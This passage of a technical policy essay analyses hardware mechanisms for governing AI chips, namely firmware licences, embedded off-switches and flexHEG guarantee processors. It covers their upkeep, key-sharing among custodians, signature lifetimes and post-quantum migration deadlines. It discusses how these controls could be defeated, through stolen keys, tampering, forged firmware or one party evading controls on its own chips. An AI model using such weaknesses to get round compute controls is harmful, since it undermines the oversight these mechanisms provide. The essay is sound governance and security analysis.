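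The algorithms are also fixed, so Petrie suggests mixing several types of block in each chip, including some with quantum-resistant signatures and some that use no cryptography. Two of these types would wear out.

- One type avoids random numbers by counting its licences in antifuses, memory cells that the chip can write only once. Two thousand cells are enough for daily licences over five years. At two licences a day, the rate in his other calculation, they would last less than three years.
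- The type without cryptography shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence reveals 50 of them. Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, after which half the secret is out and an attacker could guess a valid licence in roughly a year. Monthly renewals account for 60 of the 100. The other 40 leave room for about eight restarts a year, because each restart needs a new licence.

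A mixed chip is safer if one algorithm fails, but it works properly only while every type of block on it receives licences. The authoriser would have to run several licensing systems, and one of them would need a copy of the secret bits in every block. Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and the parties to an international agreement as options.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

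Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, use a guarantee processor next to the AI chip to monitor the chip's work. The processor can certify, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed amount of computation, and it can block work that breaks a rule. The rules are part of the processor's firmware, inside a tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosure.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a basic way to change the rules. Each new version of the firmware would need signatures from all the approvers, which would be major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would set their public keys in the guarantee processor during assembly. Each version would have a limited lifetime, perhaps one month at first and three months once the firmware is stable. An onboard clock would track this, and the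 device would lock down if a version expired before the owner installed a new one.

An update could also require approval from only k of the n parties. Petrie and Aarne give this check as a short program in which the device computes a fingerprint of the new firmware, counts the valid signatures from different authorised signers and accepts the update when the count reaches k. Different changes could have different thresholds, such as a supermajority for replacing the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a number within a set range.

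An update can also change the list of signers, so the approvers can replace an ageing or compromised key on devices already in use. The off-switch has no equivalent mechanism. Petrie and Aarne want the signatures to be quantum-resistant from the start, so that the approvers would avoid a difficult migration later.

If every approver must sign each update, a single state that loses its private key blocks all updates, including the one that would replace the key. Under the basic arrangement, a majority can still extend the lifetime of the current firmware, so the devices keep running, but nobody can patch them or change their rules. Reliable key backups would prevent this, as would a lower threshold for replacing keys.

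### How long the upkeep would have to last

Petrie and Aarne estimate how long flexHEG chips would take to displace older ones. They guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. Once a new generation is on sale, the old one remains useful in frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, according to an analysis they cite by the research institute Epoch AI. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts serious work. If that work started in January 2027, the older chips would be displaced between September 2030 and late 2034.

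The range is rough because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, and older chips will stay useful for longer if the world's stock of computing power grows more slowly than it has been.

Upkeep would begin with the first chip and continue after the last one was no longer used for frontier AI. Petrie and Aarne note that companies plan huge data centres between 2025 and 2030 and that AI development after 2030 may use the same hardware, which is why they wanted flexHEG ready by 2027. If, for example, a manufacturer sold licensed chips from the start of 2029 to the end of 2030, and the last chip ran for six years, the authoriser would have to issue quarterly renewals until the end of 2036, or 32 in total. An off-switch authoriser would start even earlier, because the factory needs the public key before it can make the first chip.

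Readers can check a design document to see what a chip needs to run and what the chip does if that is missing. The document cannot show how often an authoriser would miss a deadline over eight years, how many working chips would lock by mistake or how long states would take to agree on a patch. FlexHEG's requirements, for example, include infrequent false alarms but specify no rate.

The designers largely accept that these safeguards would need upkeep. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* says its original concept required a level of trust that would be implausible to justify before widespread real-world use, and it expects early versions to need occasional physical inspections. Such use may be a long way off, as *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a LessWrong article, reports that flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are not ready for deployment.

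### Whether a lapse should stop the chip

The three designs respond differently when authorisations stop arriving. The table assumes the versions that enforce rules.

| What goes wrong | Firmware licence | Embedded off-switch | FlexHEG with compulsory updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issuer disappears | Chips stop as their licences run out, unless the manufacturer signs firmware without the check | Chips stop when the allowance runs out or at the next restart, and no firmware update can release them | Devices lock down when their firmware expires, unless enough approvers remain to extend it |
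| The parties deadlock | With a single issuer this cannot happen; with several, chips stop as above | If the keys need several parties, chips stop as above | The rules stay as they are while enough approvers keep extending them; otherwise devices lock down |
| The network is cut | The operator can bring licences in by any channel | The operator must send nonces out and bring licences back, by satellite or on a storage device | The operator can bring updates and extensions in by any channel |

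The last row matters most to isolated data centres. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences through a data diode, a one-way link that prevents data from leaking out. That would not work for the off-switch, because each licence is issued in response to a nonce that the chip sends out. Petrie puts the outgoing data at about 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that this may worry the operators of such sites. He recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection.

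All three designs fail closed when they enforce rules. This makes neglect visible, because the chips stop and their owners complain. A safeguard that fails open can be gone for years before anyone notices. But with a design that fails closed, a clerical error at the authoriser could shut down data centres that had followed every rule.

Aarne and Petrie warn that every flexHEG device would also lock down if negotiations over the next update failed, and that an approver could use this threat to extract concessions. They consider this particularly dangerous if one approver has found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign any update and disable everyone else's chips.

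Aarne and Petrie's main remedy is to let some fraction of the approvers extend the current firmware, but the right fraction is hard to find. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two could make demands of the third. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Attestation of the firmware version would help expose this, except on chips that the state claimed to have lost. They also suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

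Extensions also give false assurance. In a dispute that lasts a year, they keep devices running without patches when the devices would otherwise have shut down.

As a compromise, an expired device could fall back on a baseline ruleset that permits only small or known-safe computations. Ordinary services could then continue while frontier research stopped. Aarne and Petrie expect this to be too difficult for early versions. The baseline would also be hard to repair, because the approvers could not force owners to install a corrected one.

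FlexHEG can also fail open. An owner might commit its chips to a set of rules for a fixed period, after which the restrictions end. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes that owners renew such commitments some time before they expire, so that others get a warning if an owner does not renew.

Early renewal would suit licences too. An authority that renewed three-month licences every month would have two months to correct a missed renewal, though it would have three times the work. But an owner who lost permission would always have at least two months left on the licence. That seems acceptable for chips in known data centres, where inspectors can visit, if it avoids accidental shutdowns. It is harder to accept for stolen chips, which are one of the main reasons for having an off-switch.

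### The update channel as a permanent duty

The designers want rules that can change because AI technology moves quickly, and a rule that makes sense one year may be useless or harmful a few years later. Aarne and Petrie add that even if nobody wanted new rules, the firmware would need patches to keep enforcing the old ones as intended. Updates can also shorten or lengthen the renewal period as needed.

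The objection to updatable controls is that whoever can update a control can also remove it. A thief with enough approvers' keys could sign firmware that permits everything, and the device would accept it as genuine. The approvers themselves could add intrusive rules, such as requiring chips to report to the authorities. The update keys therefore need protection for as long as any device accepts them.

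Dalrymple's original flexHEG concept addressed the second worry by limiting what future updates could contain. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which he co-wrote, concludes that this is probably infeasible for early versions. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and enforce the definitions in a layer of firmware that nobody can update. That layer would have to be almost perfect from the start.

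A simpler option is to make updates voluntary. Owners would then install only the changes they liked, so in practice the rules could only become looser. Voluntary updates prevent abuse by the approvers, but Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that nobody could force an owner to patch a security flaw. The problem is smaller if the devices are used only for verification, because each one attests to the version it is running and other parties can decide whether to accept that version.

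The objection is correct that an update channel creates a permanent duty, but removing the channel would not end that duty. The off-switch has fixed keys and no way to update its security blocks, yet its authoriser must protect the licence key for just as long and cannot replace it after a leak. A channel that needs several parties' signatures looks like the better risk, since its owners can at least repair it.

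The flexHEG design is also easier to retire than the off-switch. When the last flexHEG chips are no longer worth controlling, the approvers can sign a final update that removes the expiry date. An off-switch authoriser cannot issue a final licence, because the allowance returns to zero at every restart. It must either keep signing licences until the last owner scraps the last chip, or publish the private key and release every chip that depends on it.

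### Heim's reservations and the designers' replies

Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, co-wrote a 2024 RAND Corporation working paper on hardware mechanisms. He has supported research on them but cautioned against relying on them too heavily. One of his reservations is that a mechanism on a chip gives assurances about the chip rather than about what AI does in the world, which is what governments want.

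*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that a device that searches software for vulnerabilities cannot detect whether its user means to repair or exploit them. The designers would use inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find out, which all need their own staff and budgets.

Heim has also stressed that the mechanism must hold against an owner who has physical possession of the chip. Petrie's answer is to use thousands of blocks, which are meant to make each chip expensive to unlock. Petrie and Aarne admit that a nation-state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. Heim's caution seems justified, at least until someone has tested the designs.

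New hardware would also take time to make up most of the chips in use. The designers propose starting with firmware updates and components that operators can add to existing servers, and accepting weaker security in the meantime. This would shorten the wait, but the authoriser would have to maintain both the temporary system and its replacement until the older chips were no longer in use.

Heim's most important point for upkeep comes from a 2023 paper with Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They argue that better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given level of performance, so more developers can do it. A limit on computation therefore weakens over time, even if every key is safe and every chip complies with it.

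Aarne and Petrie agree that computations below a fixed limit could eventually become dangerous, and want the parties to monitor and renegotiate their technical thresholds. FlexHEG could deliver a revised limit in an ordinary update if the approvers agreed on one. If they only kept extending the old firmware, the chips would continue to certify accurately that each training run had stayed below a limit that no longer prevented dangerous models from being trained.

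## Theory: estimating how long a safeguard lasts

An authoriser that renews chip licences until 2036 achieves little if someone learns to forge its signatures in 2033. Planners can check for this risk by comparing how long they need a signature algorithm to stay secure with how long they expect it to. *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* (Mosca, 2015) argues that organisations must replace vulnerable algorithms before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data needs long-term protection.

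### Mosca's inequality

This argument is usually written as an inequality, x + y > z, where x is the number of years the protection must hold, y is the number of years migration to a new algorithm takes, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old one. If x + y is greater than z, the organisation is already late, because even if it starts migrating today, it will go on using the old algorithm for y years, and whatever it protects on the last day must stay safe for another x years.

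For encrypted data, x is the time the data must stay secret, because an eavesdropper can store it now and decrypt it later. However, a signature forged ten years from now cannot undo a check completed today. *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN* (2026), a framework for migrating corporate networks, therefore calculates a separate margin for authentication, in which x is the required lifetime of the identity, root of trust or signed item.

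That lifetime varies widely between uses of the same algorithm:

- **A live attestation** matters only until the regulator has acted on it, which takes a day at most. The next check uses a new nonce, so x is close to zero.
- **An archived attestation** may have to prove in 2042 what a chip was running in 2027. Once the algorithm breaks, anyone can produce a report dated 2027, and a court cannot tell it from a genuine one. Here x is 15 years.
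- **A boot key fixed in silicon** must keep out forged firmware at every start-up until the owner scraps the chip. Here x is the service life of the last chip sold with the old key, say six years, and no update can shorten it.

In the table, y is four years, the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's guess for how long it would take to add new hardware to all leading chip designs. A positive margin means the safeguard would fail while it is still needed.

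| Use | x | y | x + y | Margin if z = 10 | Margin if z = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live attestation | 0 | 4 | 4 | −6 | −11 |
| Archived attestation | 15 | 4 | 19 | +9 | +4 |
| Boot key fixed in silicon | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

The values of z come from *Quantum-Ready Secure WAN*, which gives 5, 10 and 15 years as planning scenarios rather than predictions. If z is 5 years, only the live attestation is safe, with a margin of one year.

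The live row assumes that chips already in use can switch to a new algorithm. Nvidia fuses its attestation keys at the factory, and if a chip cannot accept a new type of key, its live attestations depend on the old algorithm for as long as its boot key does. Some hardware also lasts much longer than six years. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) gives 10 to 20 years or more for industrial and embedded systems, and counts this time in y instead of x. A planner can count it in either x or y, but not both.

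Nobody knows z. *GAUGE* (2026), a framework for measuring cryptographic security, treats it probabilistically. The best policy is then to migrate once the estimated chance of a break passes a threshold. Mosca's inequality is the special case in which the date of the break is certain. An official retirement date for an algorithm therefore depends on an unstated judgement about risk. The date may suit short-lived uses but still be too late for long-lived ones.

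Other timing models can lead to different advice from Mosca's. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) cites a comparison by Baradziej that traces the differences to how each model represents the arrival of a quantum computer, how heavily it discounts future losses, and whether it counts the interception of encrypted data as a present harm. Whether interception is counted matters little for signatures.

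### Preserving archived signatures

An archive can shorten x for old attestations by adding newer signatures before the old algorithm fails.

1. When the verifier checks a report, the archive saves it with everything a later reader would need to check it again: the certificates, the revocation answers and the reference measurements.
2. The archive computes a fingerprint of the whole bundle and sends it to a timestamping authority, which adds the date and signs both.
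3. Before the algorithms behind that timestamp weaken, the archive obtains a new one, made with stronger algorithms, that covers the bundle and the old timestamp.
4. The archive repeats the third step for as long as anyone may need the evidence.

A court in 2042 would check the timestamps from newest to oldest. The newest, made with an algorithm that is still sound, might show that the previous timestamp existed in 2034, when nobody could yet forge it. The previous timestamp shows that the report existed in 2027. Nvidia's revocation answers expire after a day, but a saved answer is still useful because the timestamp shows that it was current when the verifier relied on it.

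The archive could also re-sign its records with a new key of its own. This is cheaper, but the court must then trust the archive about the dates. The chip usually can't re-sign the records, because its owner may have scrapped it.

If the timestamping authority already uses a post-quantum signature, the chip's own algorithm has to stay secure only until the archive obtains the timestamp, perhaps for a few hours. Timestamping also takes little work, since the archive can combine the fingerprints of a million reports into one and timestamp that. But a timestamp obtained after the old algorithm breaks proves only that the report existed at a time when forgery was possible. Nothing done later can fix this, and nobody may notice the problem until someone disputes the record.

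### Estimating the life of a key

Someone still has to estimate z. *History of Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Smart and Thomé, 2021) calls *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (Lenstra and Verheul, 2000) the first systematic attempt at scientific guidance on key length. Lenstra and Verheul considered only ordinary computers, because it was unclear at the time whether quantum computers were feasible.

The method takes an attack that was too expensive in the past and scales it forward. The starting point is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher from 1977 with a 56-bit key. Each user chooses the year until which they would have trusted DES, and the default is 1982. Breaking one DES key takes about half a million years of work on a minicomputer of the late 1970s. Lenstra and Verheul assume that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double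 every ten years. The amount of computing that is still out of reach in year t is therefore

500,000 × 2^((t − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((t − 1982)/10) minicomputer-years.

This grows about 200-fold per decade. For RSA, a widely used signature and encryption algorithm that an attacker can break by factoring a very large number, they also assume that better mathematics halves the work every 18 months. That is another factor of 100 per decade, so an attacker's effective computing power against RSA grows about 20,000-fold. The last step is to find the shortest RSA key that would still be too expensive to factor, using the 512-bit key that researchers factored in 1999 as a reference point.

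By this standard, a 1,024-bit RSA key was adequate until 2002. The minimum was 2,054 bits in 2023 and is 2,236 bits in 2026, so the common 2,048-bit key has been slightly too short since 2023. That doesn't mean anyone can break it. Lenstra and Verheul stress that their figures are lower bounds for a chosen level of safety, and that a responsible user stops relying on a key well before it becomes vulnerable.

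A chip designer can use the same figures to choose a boot key. A key that has to last until 2036 needs at least 2,912 bits, and a 3,072-bit key would last until 2038, if no quantum computer can break it sooner. Lenstra later published a simpler version of the method, and Giry and Bulens (2020) provide an online calculator for it in *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*.

### How the forecasts have fared

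For RSA, the forecasts have been too cautious, at least compared with public results. Lenstra and Verheul considered 512-bit keys adequate until 1986, but one was factored 13 years later, in 1999. The current public record, set in September 2026, is 896 bits, a size that was adequate until about 1998 by their figures, so the gap has grown to 28 years. It would have stayed the same if attackers had improved as fast as Lenstra and Verheul assumed.

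Other experts also expected faster progress than has occurred. The team that factored a 768-bit number in 2009 thought that 1,024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade, according to ScienceBlog's *New record in the area of prime number decomposition*. Nobody has publicly factored one yet. *On the security of 1024-bit RSA and 160-bit elliptic curve cryptography* was more accurate, rating the risk to 1,024-bit RSA as small until at least 2014. It also judged that a public effort was unlikely to make much progress towards breaking 160-bit elliptic-curve keys, a shorter alternative to RSA, by 2020. Smart and Thomé knew of no solution even to the 131-bit challenge.

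Safeguards have also failed sooner than estimated. In 1978, the inventors of RSA estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about a century of computing, but a number of that size was factored about ten years later. Public factoring records also understate what a government can do, because academics mostly rely on free computing time. Lenstra and Verheul thought it safe to assume that secret work was many years ahead of published work.

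Factoring has recently become cheaper. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number in September 2026 using about $414,000 worth of computing. Lu estimates that he cut the cost of the most expensive stage tenfold. Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, set the 896-bit record the same month with a computation that took ten days, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026). Both men used AI to adapt existing software to GPUs, and neither found a better algorithm. Weis warned that organisations with large data centres are increasingly able to attack 1,024-bit keys.

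Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times the effort of Lu's factorisation. At the pace of progress Lenstra and Verheul assumed, closing that gap would take about 23 years.

Extrapolation works worst when someone finds a new method of attack, because past trends don't predict such discoveries. Lenstra and Verheul's figures supported using SHA-1, a function that computes 160-bit fingerprints of data, until 2013, on the explicit assumption that nobody would find a shortcut. Researchers announced a theoretical shortcut in 2005, and by 2020 they could produce two chosen documents with matching fingerprints for less than $100,000. According to Smart and Thomé, an entire family of schemes based on a different mathematical problem collapsed within a year of a first breakthrough in February 2013.

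How long a key stays secure depends on how equipment uses it as well as on its length. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a result, still awaiting peer review, that would reduce the work needed to break some uses of 2,048-bit RSA from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. The attack requires demanding conditions, but some hardware security modules and code-signing systems use RSA in the affected form.

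In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Cryptographers formed a group to assess such claims, and no public evidence has confirmed a practical break, according to Otto (2026) in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. According to Stone (2026) in *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?*, American agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries that affect part of today's cryptography. The agencies did not say which algorithms were involved, and they did not see an urgent danger to users at large. A paper that Anthropic published on 30 November concerned theoretical attacks on two post-quantum algorithms rather than RSA, and had no practical effect, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

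The rumours are poor evidence about RSA. But mathematical progress could shorten z without a quantum computer, and the lifetimes of the replacement algorithms are also uncertain. A designer who fixes a post-quantum key in silicon therefore still risks the algorithm being broken while the chip is in use.

### The chance of a missed renewal

Lenstra and Verheul wrote that nearly all the failures they had seen came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords rather than short keys. Safeguards that need upkeep can also fail because people miss deadlines.

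Suppose a safeguard needs five tasks done each year, such as renewing a certificate or publishing new reference measurements, and the people responsible complete each one 99% of the time. If misses are independent, the chance of completing all 30 tasks over six years is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, which leaves about a one in four chance of at least one lapse.

The chance of a clean record depends heavily on how reliable each renewal is. It falls to 21% at 95% reliability and rises to 97% at 99.9%. Starting each renewal early enough to allow a second attempt helps even more. If that attempt also succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of a clean record is 99.7%.

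All these figures assume that misses are independent, which is rarely true when a single vendor performs all five duties. In the extreme case, the only cause of a miss is a 1% chance each year that the vendor does nothing. Each duty is still 99% reliable, and the chance of six clean years is 0.99⁶, or 94%, which is higher than under independence. But the chance that all five duties lapse in the same year rises from one in ten billion to 1%.

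An insolvent vendor is worse still, because it also misses every later deadline. If the vendor has a 2% chance of becoming insolvent each year, on top of the ordinary 1% chance of missing each deadline, the chance of six years without a missed deadline falls from 74% to about 66%. Second attempts do not help, because the same vendor would have to make them. A second organisation could take over, but only if it already held the keys and the signing rights.

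### Splitting a key between custodians

The usual protection against losing a signing key is to split it into shares and give each to a different custodian, much as Petrie recommends for the off-switch. The designer must choose how many shares it takes to use the key.

If five custodians each have a 10% chance of losing their share during the key's life, a key that needs all five shares survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If any three shares are enough, the key survives unless three or more custodians lose theirs, and the probability rises to 99.1%. Even professional cryptographers have lost a share that they needed.

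Making a key easier to recover makes it easier to steal. In the last column of this table, each share also has a 10% chance of being stolen.

| Shares needed | Chance the key survives | Chance someone steals the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 8.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.046% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

Three of five is the best choice if loss and theft are equally likely and equally harmful, but their harms may differ. Losing an off-switch key would eventually stop every chip that depends on it, while a thief could secretly license chips for years. A regulator who fears theft more might prefer four of five and accept an 8% chance of losing the key.

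Custodians can reduce both risks if they meet once a year to confirm that they still have their shares, split the key again and destroy the old shares. A 10% risk over six years is about 1.7% a year, and the key would be lost only if three custodians lost their shares in the same year, so the chance of losing a three-of-five key falls from 0.86% to about 0.03%. Theft becomes equally unlikely, because shares from different years do not work together.

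Shared causes of loss can undo this as well. If three of the five custodians keep their shares in one vault, and a fire has a 10% chance of destroying it, a three-of-five key survives with probability 90% instead of 99.1%. The other two shares don't help, because they are too few to recover the key if the vault burns. Custodians who work for the same employer, or who use the same model of security module, may have a similar problem.

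All the rates in these examples are illustrative. An auditor could measure the renewal rate from a vendor's records of when each duty was due and when staff completed it. The auditor could also count lost shares at an annual meeting of custodians, but would need data from many keys over many years to estimate the loss rate reliably. Vendor insolvency is also measurable, but records from other industries may not apply to the few firms that make AI chips. Theft is the hardest to measure because a thief can copy a share and leave the original in place. A planner has to assume a theft rate and test how much the result changes with it. If the chance of theft is 20% per share instead of 10%, the chance that someone steals enough shares to rebuild a three-of-five key rises from 0.86% to 5.8%.

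## Standards and migration records: retiring algorithms and adopting post-quantum signatures

An estimate of how long an algorithm will last has little practical effect until someone sets a date for retiring it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets those dates for most of the federal government, and many private firms follow them. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets stricter dates for national security systems, such as military and intelligence networks.

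### How institutions retire an algorithm

A retirement usually has four stages.

1. Researchers publish an attack, or a standards body warns that one is likely.
2. The standards body deprecates the algorithm. Owners may keep using it, but Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that they must assess the risk and decide for themselves whether to continue.
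3. The standards body prohibits the algorithm for a given purpose, which NIST calls disallowance.
4. Manufacturers remove it from their products, so that devices no longer accept it.

Disallowing an algorithm mainly restricts the people who sign with it. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* describes a disallowed algorithm as one that can no longer be used to apply protection. But a forger will ignore NIST's rules, and a device that still accepts the old algorithm will accept the forgery. The danger ends only with the fourth stage, which is the hardest to complete for chips.

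### SHA-1 and MD5

With SHA-1, a signer signs a file's fingerprint instead of the whole file. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, which is two files with the same fingerprint. In February 2005, the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a theoretical attack that would find one in about 2⁶⁹ steps, roughly 2,000 times fewer than trial and error needs.

NIST told federal agencies in 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013, but deprecated such use from 2011. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites at the start of 2016, and the main browsers stopped accepting them in the first half of 2017. On 23 February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

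Browser makers had twelve years' warning to retire SHA-1 for websites and only just managed it, finishing within months of the first public collision. Elsewhere, SHA-1 has lasted much longer. In December 2022, NIST set 31 December 2030 as the deadline for phasing it out entirely, after which federal agencies may not buy cryptographic modules that still use it. That deadline is 25 years after the warning and 28 years after NIST standardised the replacement, SHA-2.

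Hardware contributed to the delay in retiring SHA-1. Many personal computers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records measurements at start-up. Version 1.2 of the TPM standard supports only SHA-1 for recording them. Version 2.0, published in 2014, lets the computer choose among several hash functions, but most owners of the older chip could get it only by buying a new computer.

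One overlooked service can undermine the retirement of an algorithm, as happened with MD5, an older fingerprint function. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004. In December 2008, another team used MD5's weakness to create a false certificate authority, and Microsoft warned its customers about it. Yet a Microsoft service that issued licences for remote-desktop software kept using MD5, and its certificates chained to a Microsoft root.

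In May 2012, security firms identified Flame, an espionage program found mostly on computers in the Middle East. It carried a forged signature that Windows accepted as Microsoft's own. On 3 June, Microsoft issued an emergency update that withdrew trust from three of its intermediate certificates. It also stopped its licensing service from issuing certificates that could sign software. Microsoft then strengthened the Windows update system and later blocked MD5 certificates more widely.

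Until then, signature checks on the affected computers had given false assurance. Windows had supported newer algorithms for years, but they gave no protection against Flame while Windows still accepted the old one. An AI chip vendor could make the same mistake with a forgotten signing server for an old product line, if that server's certificates chained to a root that current chips trust.

### The post-quantum timetable

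The next retirement is larger because it covers RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, which protect most secure boot and attestation today. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and in 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million. Google researchers estimated in March 2026 that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. No such machine is known to exist, but steady progress may produce one in the coming decade, according to *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies.

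NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024. That November, it published a draft transition plan, IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024). According to a table reproduced in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*, the draft would have deprecated weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030, but would not have restricted stronger elliptic-curve keys until a ban in 2035.

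On 27 October 2026, NIST finalised its plan for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA, ECDSA (the usual elliptic-curve signature) and EdDSA (a newer one) after 2030, and disallow them after 2035. The draft plan listed EdDSA only among the stronger keys, so NIST seems to have brought the deprecation of those keys forward by five years. This affects AI chips because Nvidia's Hopper GPUs sign their attestations with ECDSA on P-384, one of the stronger curves.

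The years from 2030 to 2035 are meant for lower-risk systems that are hard to change. Important federal systems have earlier deadlines under the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. The order also calls for a procurement rule that would hold contractors to NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the end of 2030. Officials had 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to propose the rule.

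The main document for national security systems is the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). The suite, CNSA 2.0, is a short list of approved algorithms. A related body, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), evaluates commercial products for these systems. According to *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027*, by the testing laboratory atsec, NIAP announced in 2026 that it would require CNSA 2.0 for new evaluations from the start of 2028, two years earlier than vendors had expected.

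| Date | What changes | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0, unless otherwise noted | National security systems |
| 1 January 2028 | NIAP refuses products unless every cryptographic function complies with CNSA 2.0 | Commercial products for national security systems |
| 1 January 2029 | NIAP stops listing non-compliant products whose evaluation began earlier | The same products |
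| 31 December 2030 | Owners must have phased out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | National security systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Agencies must use post-quantum methods to establish shared keys | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
| After 2030 | NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms | Everyone who follows NIST's standards |
| 31 December 2031 | CNSA 2.0 becomes mandatory | National security systems |
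| 31 December 2031 | Agencies must use post-quantum signatures | High-value and high-impact federal systems |
| After 2035 | NIST disallows RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms | Everyone who follows NIST's standards |

Most of these rules put encryption before signatures because data intercepted now could be decrypted later. The NSA makes an exception for firmware signatures, which it treats as more urgent than other signatures. It says engineers often cannot update the code that checks them, so the algorithm is "frequently locked in for the life of a system". It expected some manufacturers to start using quantum-resistant firmware signatures in 2025.

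The deadlines are ambitious. According to MeriTalk, NIST says that past transitions took 10 to 20 years from standardisation to full integration. Counting from August 2024, a similar transition would finish between 2034 and 2044. Meeting the 2035 deadline would therefore require a migration near the fast end of that range, and meeting the 2031 deadlines would require one faster than any in it. In October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that agencies had not prepared adequately and had not, for example, fully identified their vulnerable systems. A full inventory should reveal problems such as a forgotten service that still uses MD5.

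Some deadlines may still become earlier. In early December 2026, after American agencies said AI companies' discoveries affected some current cryptography, the NSA urged owners and vendors of national security systems to migrate faster, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026). NIST (2026) called on organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and said that it and the cryptography community should re-evaluate their projections. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that a faster schedule will follow, but NIST has given no new dates.

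Anthropic (2026) announced with OpenAI that both companies were moving up the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. They said the weaknesses they had found were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This is the most ambitious company deadline of the year, but neither firm can migrate a boot key that another company has fixed in a chip. Eight companies also endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which design their own AI chips, but not Nvidia, whose absence is no evidence about its plans.

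### Why chips are hard to migrate

A web server's owner can change its algorithm by installing new software and a new certificate. But secure boot has to begin with something that nobody can change, because otherwise an attacker could change it.

1. The chip runs a small program stored in read-only memory, which the manufacturer fixed when it made the chip.
2. This program loads the first piece of firmware, together with the vendor's public key and a signature.
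3. It computes a fingerprint of the public key and compares it with one held in write-once fuses.
4. If the fingerprints match, the program uses the key to check the signature and then runs the firmware.

The fuses can store a fingerprint of any key, since a fingerprint has the same length whatever the key's size. But if the program in read-only memory contains only the code for ECDSA, the chip cannot check a post-quantum signature at that stage, even if the vendor sends one and has spare fuses for a new key. It is much easier to replace one key with another of the same type, as Microsoft is doing with the Secure Boot certificates on personal computers.

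Petrie and Aarne point out that several components of an accelerator card typically have their own firmware and that different manufacturers make them. If one manufacturer is late in replacing the old algorithm, the card still contains a component that accepts it.

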